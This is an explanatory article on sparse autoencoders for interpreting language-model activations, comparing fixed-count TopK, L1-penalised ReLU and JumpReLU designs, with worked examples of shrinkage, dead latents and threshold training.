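# Sparse autoencoders whose number of active latents varies by token: thresholds, shared budgets and predicted k

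## What a sparse autoencoder does, and why the number of active latents might vary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an open language model from 2019 used in many SAE experiments, the vector has 768 entries.

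The entries are hard to interpret one at a time. A single entry may be large for several unrelated patterns, and a network can represent more concepts than it has entries if each concept corresponds to a direction spread over many entries. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on text-retrieval models, gives this mixing of meanings as the usual motivation for SAEs, which are meant to find a set of directions that each match one pattern. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found directions in language models for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. The decomposition should be sparse because any one token is expected to involve only a few of the many patterns a model can represent.

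### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and computes one score for each of $m$ hidden units, called latents:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

These scores are the pre-activations. Each row of the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ works as a detector whose score rises as $\mathbf{x}$ points more nearly along that row. The dictionary size, $m$, is much larger than $n$. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used about 131,000 latents on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

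A sparsity mechanism $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder adds up what remains:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is never negative, is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss small:

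$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The function $S$ penalises decompositions that are not sparse, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ weights that penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still presents the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss. Some designs omit $S$ because their $\sigma$ already limits how many scores remain nonzero.

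### Counting active latents

A latent is active on a token if its value there is above zero. The active count of a token, also called its L0, is the number of such latents:

$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 = \#\{\,i : f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0\,\}$$

The mean L0 is the number of active latents per token, averaged over many tokens. A lower count makes a decomposition easier to read but less accurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and dictionary size, improving either readability or accuracy usually means giving up some of the other. A low count doesn't help in every way, though. When Gao and colleagues raised the count, simple token-pattern explanations of latents got worse, but single latents became better predictors of known properties of text, such as its sentiment. Both trends broke down once the count came close to the width of the activation vector.

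Reconstruction accuracy has two common measures. The fraction of variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's prediction quality remains when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ replaces $\mathbf{x}$, often on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. Zeroing the activation harms predictions so much that nearly any SAE scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

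More active latents nearly always improve reconstruction, so a fair comparison of two SAEs holds the mean L0 equal. Two SAEs can both average 32 active latents per token even if one uses exactly 32 on every token and the other uses a handful on some tokens and a hundred on others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) plotted the counts for an SAE whose design fixes only the average, and found that some tokens had a single active latent while others had more than 80.

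Activations can also be counted for each latent across tokens. A dead latent has stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, and without countermeasures they found that up to 90% of latents died, which wastes capacity and computation. A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as more than 10%. Dense latents are rare, making up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, in the 131,000-latent SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but each one adds to the active count of many tokens.

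### TopK, the fixed count

The simplest way to control the active count is to fix it. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on every token and sets the rest to zero. Training then needs no sparsity penalty, so the main loss is just $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, and the experimenter chooses the count directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. At the same mean L0, TopK also reconstructed activations better in Gao and colleagues' experiments than older SAEs that used ReLU and a penalty on the size of the latent values.

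To limit dead latents, they initialized each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

TopK changes which latents are active from token to token but keeps their number fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) uses the term "adaptive sparsity" for a code whose set of non-zero latents changes with the input, and counts it as an advantage that the set can also grow and shrink with the input's complexity.

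For example, suppose an SAE has six latents, and tokens A, B and C have the following pre-activations.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 | Kept by TopK, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 and 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 and 1.8 |

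A count of two suits token B. Token A has only one strong score, so TopK also keeps a score of 0.3, which may not reflect a real pattern. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an encoder's score for an absent pattern tends to be low but not always negative, so weak positive scores are often false positives. Token C has three fairly strong scores, and TopK drops the lowest of them, 1.5.

We can estimate the effect of this on the squared error by assuming that the decoder directions have length one and are at right angles, and that each positive pre-activation is the true amount of its direction in the vector. Leaving out a latent with value $v$ then adds $v^2$ to the squared error. Dropping the 0.3 from A would add 0.09, while dropping the 1.5 from C adds 2.25. An SAE with counts of one, two and three on these tokens would have the same mean L0 as TopK and a total squared error lower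 by 2.16. Real directions overlap, so this estimate is only a guide, but TopK also relies on the assumption that larger scores matter more. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, calls this assumption the monotonic importance heuristic.

TopK also causes a problem in training. Latent 4 has its highest score on C, but TopK zeroes that score, so the reconstruction loss on these three tokens does not improve latent 4. If this happens batch after batch, the latent can go dead.

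### The argument for a variable count

I built the example so that a fixed count would look bad.

Whether real activations differ in this way is an empirical question, and the people who proposed variable counts started from a conjecture. Ayonrinde hypothesizes that the fixed $k$ is a key drawback of TopK. Gao and colleagues list the fixed count among the limitations of their own method, call it "likely suboptimal" and suggest ideally constraining the average instead.

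The clearest case is the start-of-text token, a special marker that many models receive at the beginning of each text. Nothing comes before it, so its activation vector is the same every time, and one latent pointing along that vector could reproduce it. TopK still uses $k$ latents on it. When Ayonrinde let the count vary, the distribution of counts had two peaks, and the start-of-text token accounted for the one at the smaller count, about 10 latents. Bussmann and colleagues also traced the low-count peak in their distribution to this token.

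Using fewer latents on the start-of-text token, however, frees few for other tokens. Bussmann and colleagues cut their training text into sequences of up to 128 tokens. If each full sequence opens with one start-of-text token, and that token needs one latent where TopK with $k = 32$ uses 32, a variable count frees 31 activations for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a latent each. A variable count can only matter much if ordinary tokens also differ in how many latents they need.

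In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of concepts needed varies by token. They suggest that a simple conjunction should need very few and specialised terminology many. Their argument uses local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which data vary near a given point. If activations vary in five ways near one token and in fifty near another, a fixed count of twenty active latents adds noise to the simple token and misses structure in the complex one. Hindupur and colleagues reach a similar view from the geometry of the encoder. They argue that TopK implicitly assumes that every concept has the same dimension, whereas a model may represent truth along a single direction and the days of the week in a plane. But they also find that TopK can separate some concepts that no flat boundary separates, which SAEs with a separate cut-off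 for each latent can't do.

Measurements of dimension give the argument some support. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) estimated the local dimension around each token in four open language models by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The estimates varied widely, and in GPT-2 their distribution had at least three distinct peaks. But the study used input embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up before any processing, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on activations from the middle of the network.

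In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations inside two language models. It rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data with stable statistics. This is closer to what the argument needs, but they estimated dimension at each position across many texts, so the result compares late tokens with early ones in general and doesn't show how many concepts a particular token carries. They also argue that standard SAEs implicitly assume that counts come from the same distribution at every position. This is a difficulty for variable counts too, because an SAE can let its count vary from token to token and still make that assumption.

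There is a further step between dimension and active count, and I think it is the weakest one.

 

The number of latents a token needs depends on the dictionary. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for each possible vector, but that such an SAE would be of no interest. Lubana and colleagues prove a more practical version. If the fixed count is no larger than the local dimension, an SAE can still achieve low error, but only by switching between different sets of latents for nearby vectors. A count that is too low may therefore break one smooth structure into many fragments without causing poor reconstruction scores.

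An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that letting the number of active latents vary may not help much by itself. They changed the selection rule of trained SAEs at test time, using either a fixed count or a single fixed threshold for all latents, which lets the count differ between tokens. At the same mean L0, the two rules gave nearly the same reconstruction error for SAEs trained with ReLU and for a version of TopK trained at several values of $k$ at once. With ordinary TopK, the threshold did no better than the fixed count up to the $k$ used in training, and did worse beyond it. However, a single threshold is a crude way to distribute latents, and none of these SAEs had been trained with the rule being tested, so learning a dictionary and a variable count together could still help.

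Mechanisms that try to vary the number of active latents by token differ in three ways that matter for judging them: what makes the number vary, whether they shrink the values of the latents they keep, and what can go wrong in training.

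## The L1 penalty with ReLU: a variable count paid for in shrunken values

Early SAEs for language models already let the active count vary, and they needed no special machinery to do it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model, and later papers used their recipe as the baseline to beat. Its sparsity mechanism is ReLU, a function that replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive scores alone. Its penalty is the L1 norm, which for non-negative values is just their sum:

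$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

A latent is active whenever its pre-activation is positive, and neither term fixes how many latents are active on a token. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of a latent's value, at the same rate for every latent on every token. Raising a latent's value slightly from zero therefore lowers the loss only if the squared error falls by more than $\lambda$ per unit. More latents meet this condition on a token whose activation vector has many strong components than on a simpler token.

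The L1 penalty applies to the latents' magnitudes, though, so it affects the count only indirectly. One latent with a value of 5 adds as much to the penalty as five latents with a value of 1, and a latent with a value of 0.01 adds almost nothing. The count also depends on the activation vector's length. Doubling every entry doubles each component, so more components reduce the reconstruction error by enough to outweigh their penalty, even though the token has the same patterns in the same proportions. Gao and colleagues removed this source of variation by scaling every input vector to length one. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024 instead scales the whole dataset by a single constant, which preserves the differences in length between tokens.

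### How the penalty shrinks values

Take one latent on one token, with a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one, and suppose that the activation vector is exactly $a\mathbf{d}$ for some positive amount $a$. If the latent has the value $f$, the reconstruction is $f\mathbf{d}$ and the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, which equals zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the loss only rises as $f$ moves up from zero, so the best value is zero:

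$$f^* = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, the loss is lowest at a value of 1.75, where the squared error is 0.0625 and the penalty is 0.875, for a total of 0.9375. The correct value of 2 has no error but a penalty of 1. With $a = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at zero, where it is 0.04, compared with 0.1 at the correct value.

So the latent stays off when the true amount is below $\lambda/2$, and its activation is reduced by $\lambda/2$ whenever it is on. Because the reduction is constant, weak activations lose the largest share. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a true amount of 2 loses an eighth of its size and a true amount of 0.5 loses half.

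Gao and colleagues trace this effect to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a regression method with the same penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the effect for an SAE with a single latent whose pattern is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Because $p$ cancels out, the formula predicts that common and rare latents shrink by the same amount.

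### Rejecting noise with ReLU

The formula assumes that the latent can take its best value on each token. A real encoder must compute that value from a pre-activation, and with ReLU it controls the cut-off mainly through the bias, the constant it adds to each latent's score. The pre-activations of tokens A, B and C from the six-latent example show what changing the bias can do.

| Token | Values under ReLU | Active count | Values after lowering every bias by 1 | Active count |
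|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2, 3.0, 2.0, 0.1, 0.3 | 5 | 2.0, 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.4, 2.5, 1.8, 1.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 6 | 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 3 |

Plain ReLU keeps nearly every score, including some that are probably noise. Lowering the biases gives counts of one, two and three, which suit these tokens, but it also makes every value kept 1 too small. Under the same assumptions as the earlier TopK estimate, the total squared error is 7.00, so ReLU does worse here than TopK with $k = 2$, which has an error of 3.16. Shrinkage of the six values kept accounts for 6.00 of ReLU's error, and keeping them at their full size would reduce the total to 1.00.

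Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same conflict to argue for a threshold separate from the bias. ReLU's output rises in a straight line from zero at the cut-off, so a score just above the cut-off always gets a value just above zero. The encoder can steepen the line by scaling up the latent's row, but this corrects the value at only one score. For example, if the encoder multiplies a latent's raw score by 1.5 and then subtracts 1, a score of 2 correctly stays 2, but 1.5 becomes 1.25 and 3 becomes 3.5.

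On every token where a latent is active, the penalty pushes the latent's bias down with the same force, $\lambda$, whatever the latent's value. The reconstruction loss pushes back, and training settles on a compromise that usually leaves some noise. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), observe that SAEs of this type tend to have many latents active at very low values. Gao and colleagues found related evidence by generating simple explanations of latents from short token patterns. At a similar mean L0, the explanations for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the latents' activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that ReLU latents have more spurious activations. Part of the variation in an L1 SAE's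 active count may therefore come from noise.

### The decoder-norm loophole

The derivation assumed a decoder direction of length one. Without some constraint on length, training could lower the L1 penalty without making the decomposition any sparser. Suppose that training divides a latent's encoder row and bias by 10 and multiplies its decoder direction by 10. The latent's value falls to a tenth of what it was, but the product $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ stays the same. The reconstruction and the active count don't change, yet the L1 penalty on that latent falls by 90%. Repeating this rescaling could bring the penalty close to zero.

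Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length one. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team dropped that constraint and instead weighted each value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Dividing $f_i$ by 10 and multiplying $\mathbf{d}_i$ by 10 leaves this sum unchanged, so the SAE can't reduce the penalty by rescaling. Anthropic considered this penalty the most important change to its recipe since *Towards Monosemanticity*. For analysis, the team converts the trained SAE into an equivalent one with decoder directions of length one.

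The weighted penalty doesn't prevent shrinkage. The product $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ is the length of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The derivation for $f$ also applies to this length, so an isolated contribution is still $\lambda/2$ too short. Anthropic's account of the new recipe lists shrinkage among the things left to improve.

### How much values shrink in practice

Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers. For each layer, they trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. On average, a reconstruction was 0.84 to 0.89 times as long as the original vector in the first five layers and 0.995 times as long in the last.

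A ratio below one can have causes other than shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues show that an SAE with no bias in its values still produces reconstructions that are too short on average, unless they are perfect. For example, suppose a vector has two equally long components at right angles, and the SAE reproduces one perfectly but has no latent for the other. The reconstruction is 71% as long as the original, even though no active latent has too small a value. Wright and Sharkey's ratios therefore probably overstate shrinkage.

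To separate shrinkage from missing components, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used a measure called relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{x}\right]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Multiplying every reconstruction by $1/\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve. A $\gamma$ below one indicates shrinkage. In the two-component example, $\gamma$ is exactly one. The next table gives results for L1 SAEs with about 197,000 latents, trained on the outputs of the attention heads at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B.

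| $\lambda$ | Mean L0 | $\gamma$ | Best rescaling, $1/\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 1.40 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 1.27 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 1.19 |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 0.878 | 1.14 |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 0.895 | 1.12 |

Shrinkage is worst in the sparsest SAEs, as the derivation predicts, because a lower count requires a higher $\lambda$. It was still about 10% when the average token had 330 active latents. Shrinkage also depends heavily on which activations the SAE reconstructs. In Pythia-2.8B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-70m, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.93 to 0.98 on the residual stream at layers 4, 12 and 16, and from 0.75 to 0.87 on the attention outputs at layer 16, excluding one run with almost no active latents.

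### Repairing the values after training

If the penalty only made values too small, the problem would be easy to fix by training the SAE with the penalty, freezing the choice of active latents, and then correcting their values without the penalty. Three groups tried versions of this in 2024.

Wright and Sharkey trained a scaling factor for each latent in their Pythia-70m SAEs, using 100 million tokens and no sparsity penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, so the same latents stayed active. Averaged over the six layers, the scaling factors alone cut the squared error by 6.0% and closed 15.6% of the perplexity gap, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 8.8% and 24.1%. When Wright and Sharkey also trained parts of the encoder, the number of active latents rose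 sharply, so the penalty was still needed to keep the encoder sparse.

The repair also tested the formula. If every latent loses the same amount, the average increase from the repair should not depend on a latent's strength or frequency. In the layer that Wright and Sharkey studied most closely, the increase had almost no correlation with log strength (−0.08), though this rose to 0.38 after controlling for frequency. It correlated clearly with log frequency (0.57), which the formula does not predict. The derivation left out the overlap between real latents. Wright and Sharkey suggest that this overlap adds noise to the encoder's scores, especially for rare latents, and that the noise causes a separate underestimate that a repair to the decoder can't remove.

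Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active on each token, then kept the decoder fixed and searched for the non-negative values of those latents that gave the lowest squared error. For ReLU SAEs, the new values were higher on average. For TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, the changes were smaller and about equally up and down. This is direct evidence that the penalty causes the underestimate. Even with the corrected values, ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs.

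Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues got a similar result on a one-layer model. They froze an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their Gated SAE, which has separate steps for selecting the active latents and estimating their values. They conclude that most of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from better encoder and decoder directions.

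The researchers also compared the decoders alone, discarding the encoders and using a search algorithm to choose latents for each vector. Decoders from SAEs trained at a mean L0 of around 100 usually beat those trained at around 10, even when the algorithm could use only 10 latents. The best L1 decoder came from an SAE with a mean L0 of about 99 and performed about as well as the best Gated decoder, whose SAE had a mean L0 of about 20. A strong L1 penalty may therefore damage the dictionary itself, and correcting the values later would not undo that. The researchers point out that weak activations inflate the mean L0 of L1 SAEs, so the comparison is imperfect.

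### Choosing λ and keeping latents alive

An experimenter who wants a mean L0 of 50 cannot simply ask for it. The usual method is a sweep: train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and see what counts they produce. The right range of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations and on how the loss is normalised, so values from different papers are not comparable. Anthropic scales each dataset so that its vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries, to give $\lambda$ the same meaning across models. The mean L0 still differed widely in its SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on small models:

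| Activations | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of a one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Neurons at layer 2 of a four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Residual stream at layer 2 of a four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

The number of active latents can also change when the loss hardly does. When Anthropic trained an SAE with half as many latents for twice as long, the squared error and the L1 norm changed by less than 1%, but the mean L0 fell by 30%. This can happen because very weak activations count toward L0 while adding almost nothing to the L1 penalty.

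Dead latents complicate a sweep further. On Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had an L1 SAE with $\lambda = 0.00005$ and a mean L0 of 27.8. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.00003 at the same learning rate should have raised the mean L0, but the resulting SAE had a mean of 25.2. Only 3% of its latents were alive, compared with 88% in the first SAE.

The derivation suggests how the penalty can kill latents. Early in training, a latent's direction does not yet match any pattern well, so the useful amount $a$ is small and the best value is often zero. Once the latent is off on every token, ReLU passes no gradient to its encoder row, so it cannot recover. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of February 2024 gives a similar account, in which the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction.

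Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling. At intervals during training, they reset the encoder weights of these latents to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Resampling can make dead latents active again, but it disturbs training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raised it again over the next 1,000 steps. They also found that resampling increased both the mean L0 and the loss recovered, which made sweeps harder to run. They saw little pattern in which runs ended with many dead latents.

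Anthropic's April 2024 recipe raises $\lambda$ linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. This warm-up lets latents learn something useful before the full penalty applies. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the team stopped resampling. However, the recipe also changed the penalty and the starting weights, and the team did not test every change separately, so the results don't show how much the warm-up contributed. The norm-weighted penalty probably helped, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues also no longer needed resampling after they switched Gated SAEs to it.

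### Penalties that level off

Another approach is to use a penalty that levels off for large values. Anthropic's team tried replacing each $f_i$ in the sum with a multiple of $\tanh(Bf_i)$, where $B$ is a constant. This function is nearly linear close to zero, so it discourages weak activations just as L1 does, but it flattens out for large values and so puts almost no pressure on strong activations to shrink. The new SAEs had higher loss recovered at the same mean L0, often by a wide margin. They were also much harder to interpret, which the team attributed to a larger number of dense latents, some of them active on well over 10% of tokens. Adjusting the penalty did not solve the problem, and Anthropic set the idea aside. A replacement for L1 can therefore reduce shrinkage and improve reconstruction but still produce a dictionary that is harder for people to interpret.

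Anthropic later confirmed that moving from L1 SAEs to Gated or TopK SAEs significantly improved reconstruction at a given mean L0. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) kept a penalty on values but changed it during training from the sum of $f_i$ to the sum of $f_i^{0.2}$. This method, called p-annealing, matched Gated SAEs on models of chess and Othello. As the exponent approaches zero, the sum approaches the number of active latents, which would be the natural quantity to penalise if it had a gradient to train on.

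## JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active latents directly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a way to train them even though that number has no ordinary gradient. Each latent $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$, a positive number that training adjusts. The sparsity mechanism compares the latent's pre-activation $z$ with this threshold:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

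A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. Because the threshold now sets the cut-off, training can adjust the bias and the encoder row to make the values accurate.

The loss adds a fixed charge for each active latent:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(\pi_i(\mathbf{x}) - \theta_i)$$

Here $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is one for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The sum is the token's active count, or L0, so this is called the L0 penalty. An active latent adds $\lambda$ to the penalty whether its value is 5 or 0.01.

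In the earlier example of a single latent whose direction has length one and whose true amount on a token is $a$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda$ when the latent is on. The penalty $\lambda$ does not depend on $f$, so the loss is lowest at $f = a$, whereas the L1 penalty gave $f = a - \lambda/2$. The L0 penalty therefore removes the direct cause of shrinkage, but the values can still be inaccurate because overlap between latents can add noise to the encoder's scores.

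Each latent is active only if its score exceeds its own threshold. No rule fixes the number of active latents, so it varies by token. In the six-latent example, suppose latent 5 has a threshold of 0.5 and the others have a threshold of 1.

| Token | Values under JumpReLU | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1 |
| B | 3.0, 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 2.5, 1.8, 1.5, 0.6 | 4 |

Under the same assumptions as before, JumpReLU's total squared error is 0.64, compared with 3.16 for TopK with $k = 2$ and 7.00 for ReLU with lowered biases. JumpReLU uses one more activation than TopK here. If every threshold were 1, token C would lose its activation of 0.6, the mean L0 would equal TopK's, and the error would be 1.00.

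As with L1, the number of active latents rises with the norm of the activation vector, so a high count can come from a strong activation or a complicated one.

### Training a threshold without a gradient

Gradient descent updates each parameter using the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. On a single token, a small change in $\theta_i$ almost always leaves the loss unchanged, because the same latents stay active with the same values. The loss changes only when $\theta_i$ crosses the token's score for latent $i$, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at that jump, where it is undefined.

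Averaging over all tokens smooths out the jumps. Suppose that $\theta_i$ rises by a tiny amount $\delta$. The latent then switches off on tokens with scores between $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i + \delta$. These make up a share $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of all tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations. On each of these tokens the penalty falls by $\lambda$, while the squared error changes by an amount that depends on how useful the latent was. The expected loss therefore does have a gradient:

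$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(\mathbf{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i(\mathbf{x}) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Writing $\mathbf{e}$ for the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the quantity $I_i(\mathbf{x})$ is $2\theta_i$ times the dot product $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$.

The first term in the brackets is the average rise in squared error when the latent switches off on a token exactly at its threshold. At the threshold, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ could either include the latent or leave it out. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count it as half on, which makes $I_i$ equal the exact difference in squared error between having the latent off and having it on.

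This gradient isn't directly available in training, because a batch almost never contains a token exactly at the threshold. The next step is to use nearby tokens instead. Kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates the density at a point from the number of samples close to it. With a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold and a batch of $N$ tokens, the estimate of the gradient is

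$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\text{tokens in window}} \big(I_i(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\big)$$

For example, take a batch of 1,000 tokens with $\lambda = 1$, $\theta_i = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Four tokens have scores in the window, two just above the threshold and two just below. Suppose the latent is isolated and its scores are accurate. When it is on, it leaves no error along its direction, so $I_i = 0$ for the first two tokens. For the other two, the reconstruction lacks about 0.8 of that direction, so $I_i$ is about $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.28$. The four terms are −1, −1, 0.28 and 0.28, and dividing their sum by $N\varepsilon = 100$ gives a gradient of −0.0144. Because the gradient is negative, a higher threshold would lower the expected loss, so training raises the threshold.

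A straight-through estimator lets ordinary training software compute this estimate. The forward pass keeps the hard threshold. In the backward pass, when a score lies in the window, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace two derivatives with respect to $\theta_i$ that would otherwise be zero. They use $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for JumpReLU and $-1/\varepsilon$ for the step function in the penalty. The chain rule multiplies the JumpReLU term by the derivative of the squared error with respect to $f_i$, $-2\,\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$, which gives $I_i/\varepsilon$. The penalty contributes $-\lambda/\varepsilon$. The sum of these two terms, averaged over the batch, equals the kernel estimate.

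Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the window with triangular, Gaussian or Epanechnikov kernels, which weight tokens by their distance from the threshold. They train the logarithm of each threshold so that the threshold stays positive.

### Where the threshold settles

A threshold stops changing when the average $I_i$ at the threshold equals $\lambda$. At that point, switching on a latent that has just reached its threshold reduces the squared error by as much as it adds to the penalty.

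For an isolated latent with accurate scores, we can solve for this point. On a token with a true amount of $\theta$, the squared error is zero if the latent is on and $\theta^2$ if it is off. The two costs balance when $\theta^2 = \lambda$, so

$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

When the threshold is below this value, the gradient is negative, so training raises the threshold, and training lowers it when it is above. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent outputs 0 for amounts below 1 and outputs 2 for an amount of 2.

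If all latents were like this, they would all have the same threshold. Separate thresholds are useful because encoder scores are more reliable for some latents than for others. Suppose that for a quarter of the tokens scoring at a latent's threshold, its pattern is absent. Switching the latent on then raises the squared error by $\theta^2$ on those tokens and lowers it by $\theta^2$ on the rest, an average reduction of $\theta^2/2$. The threshold therefore settles at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, or about 1.41 when $\lambda = 1$. A threshold can also settle below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ if weak scores tend to be smaller than the missing amount. With $\lambda = 1$, latent 5 in the example would keep its threshold of 0.5 only if a score of 0.5 went with an average missing amount of 1.25.

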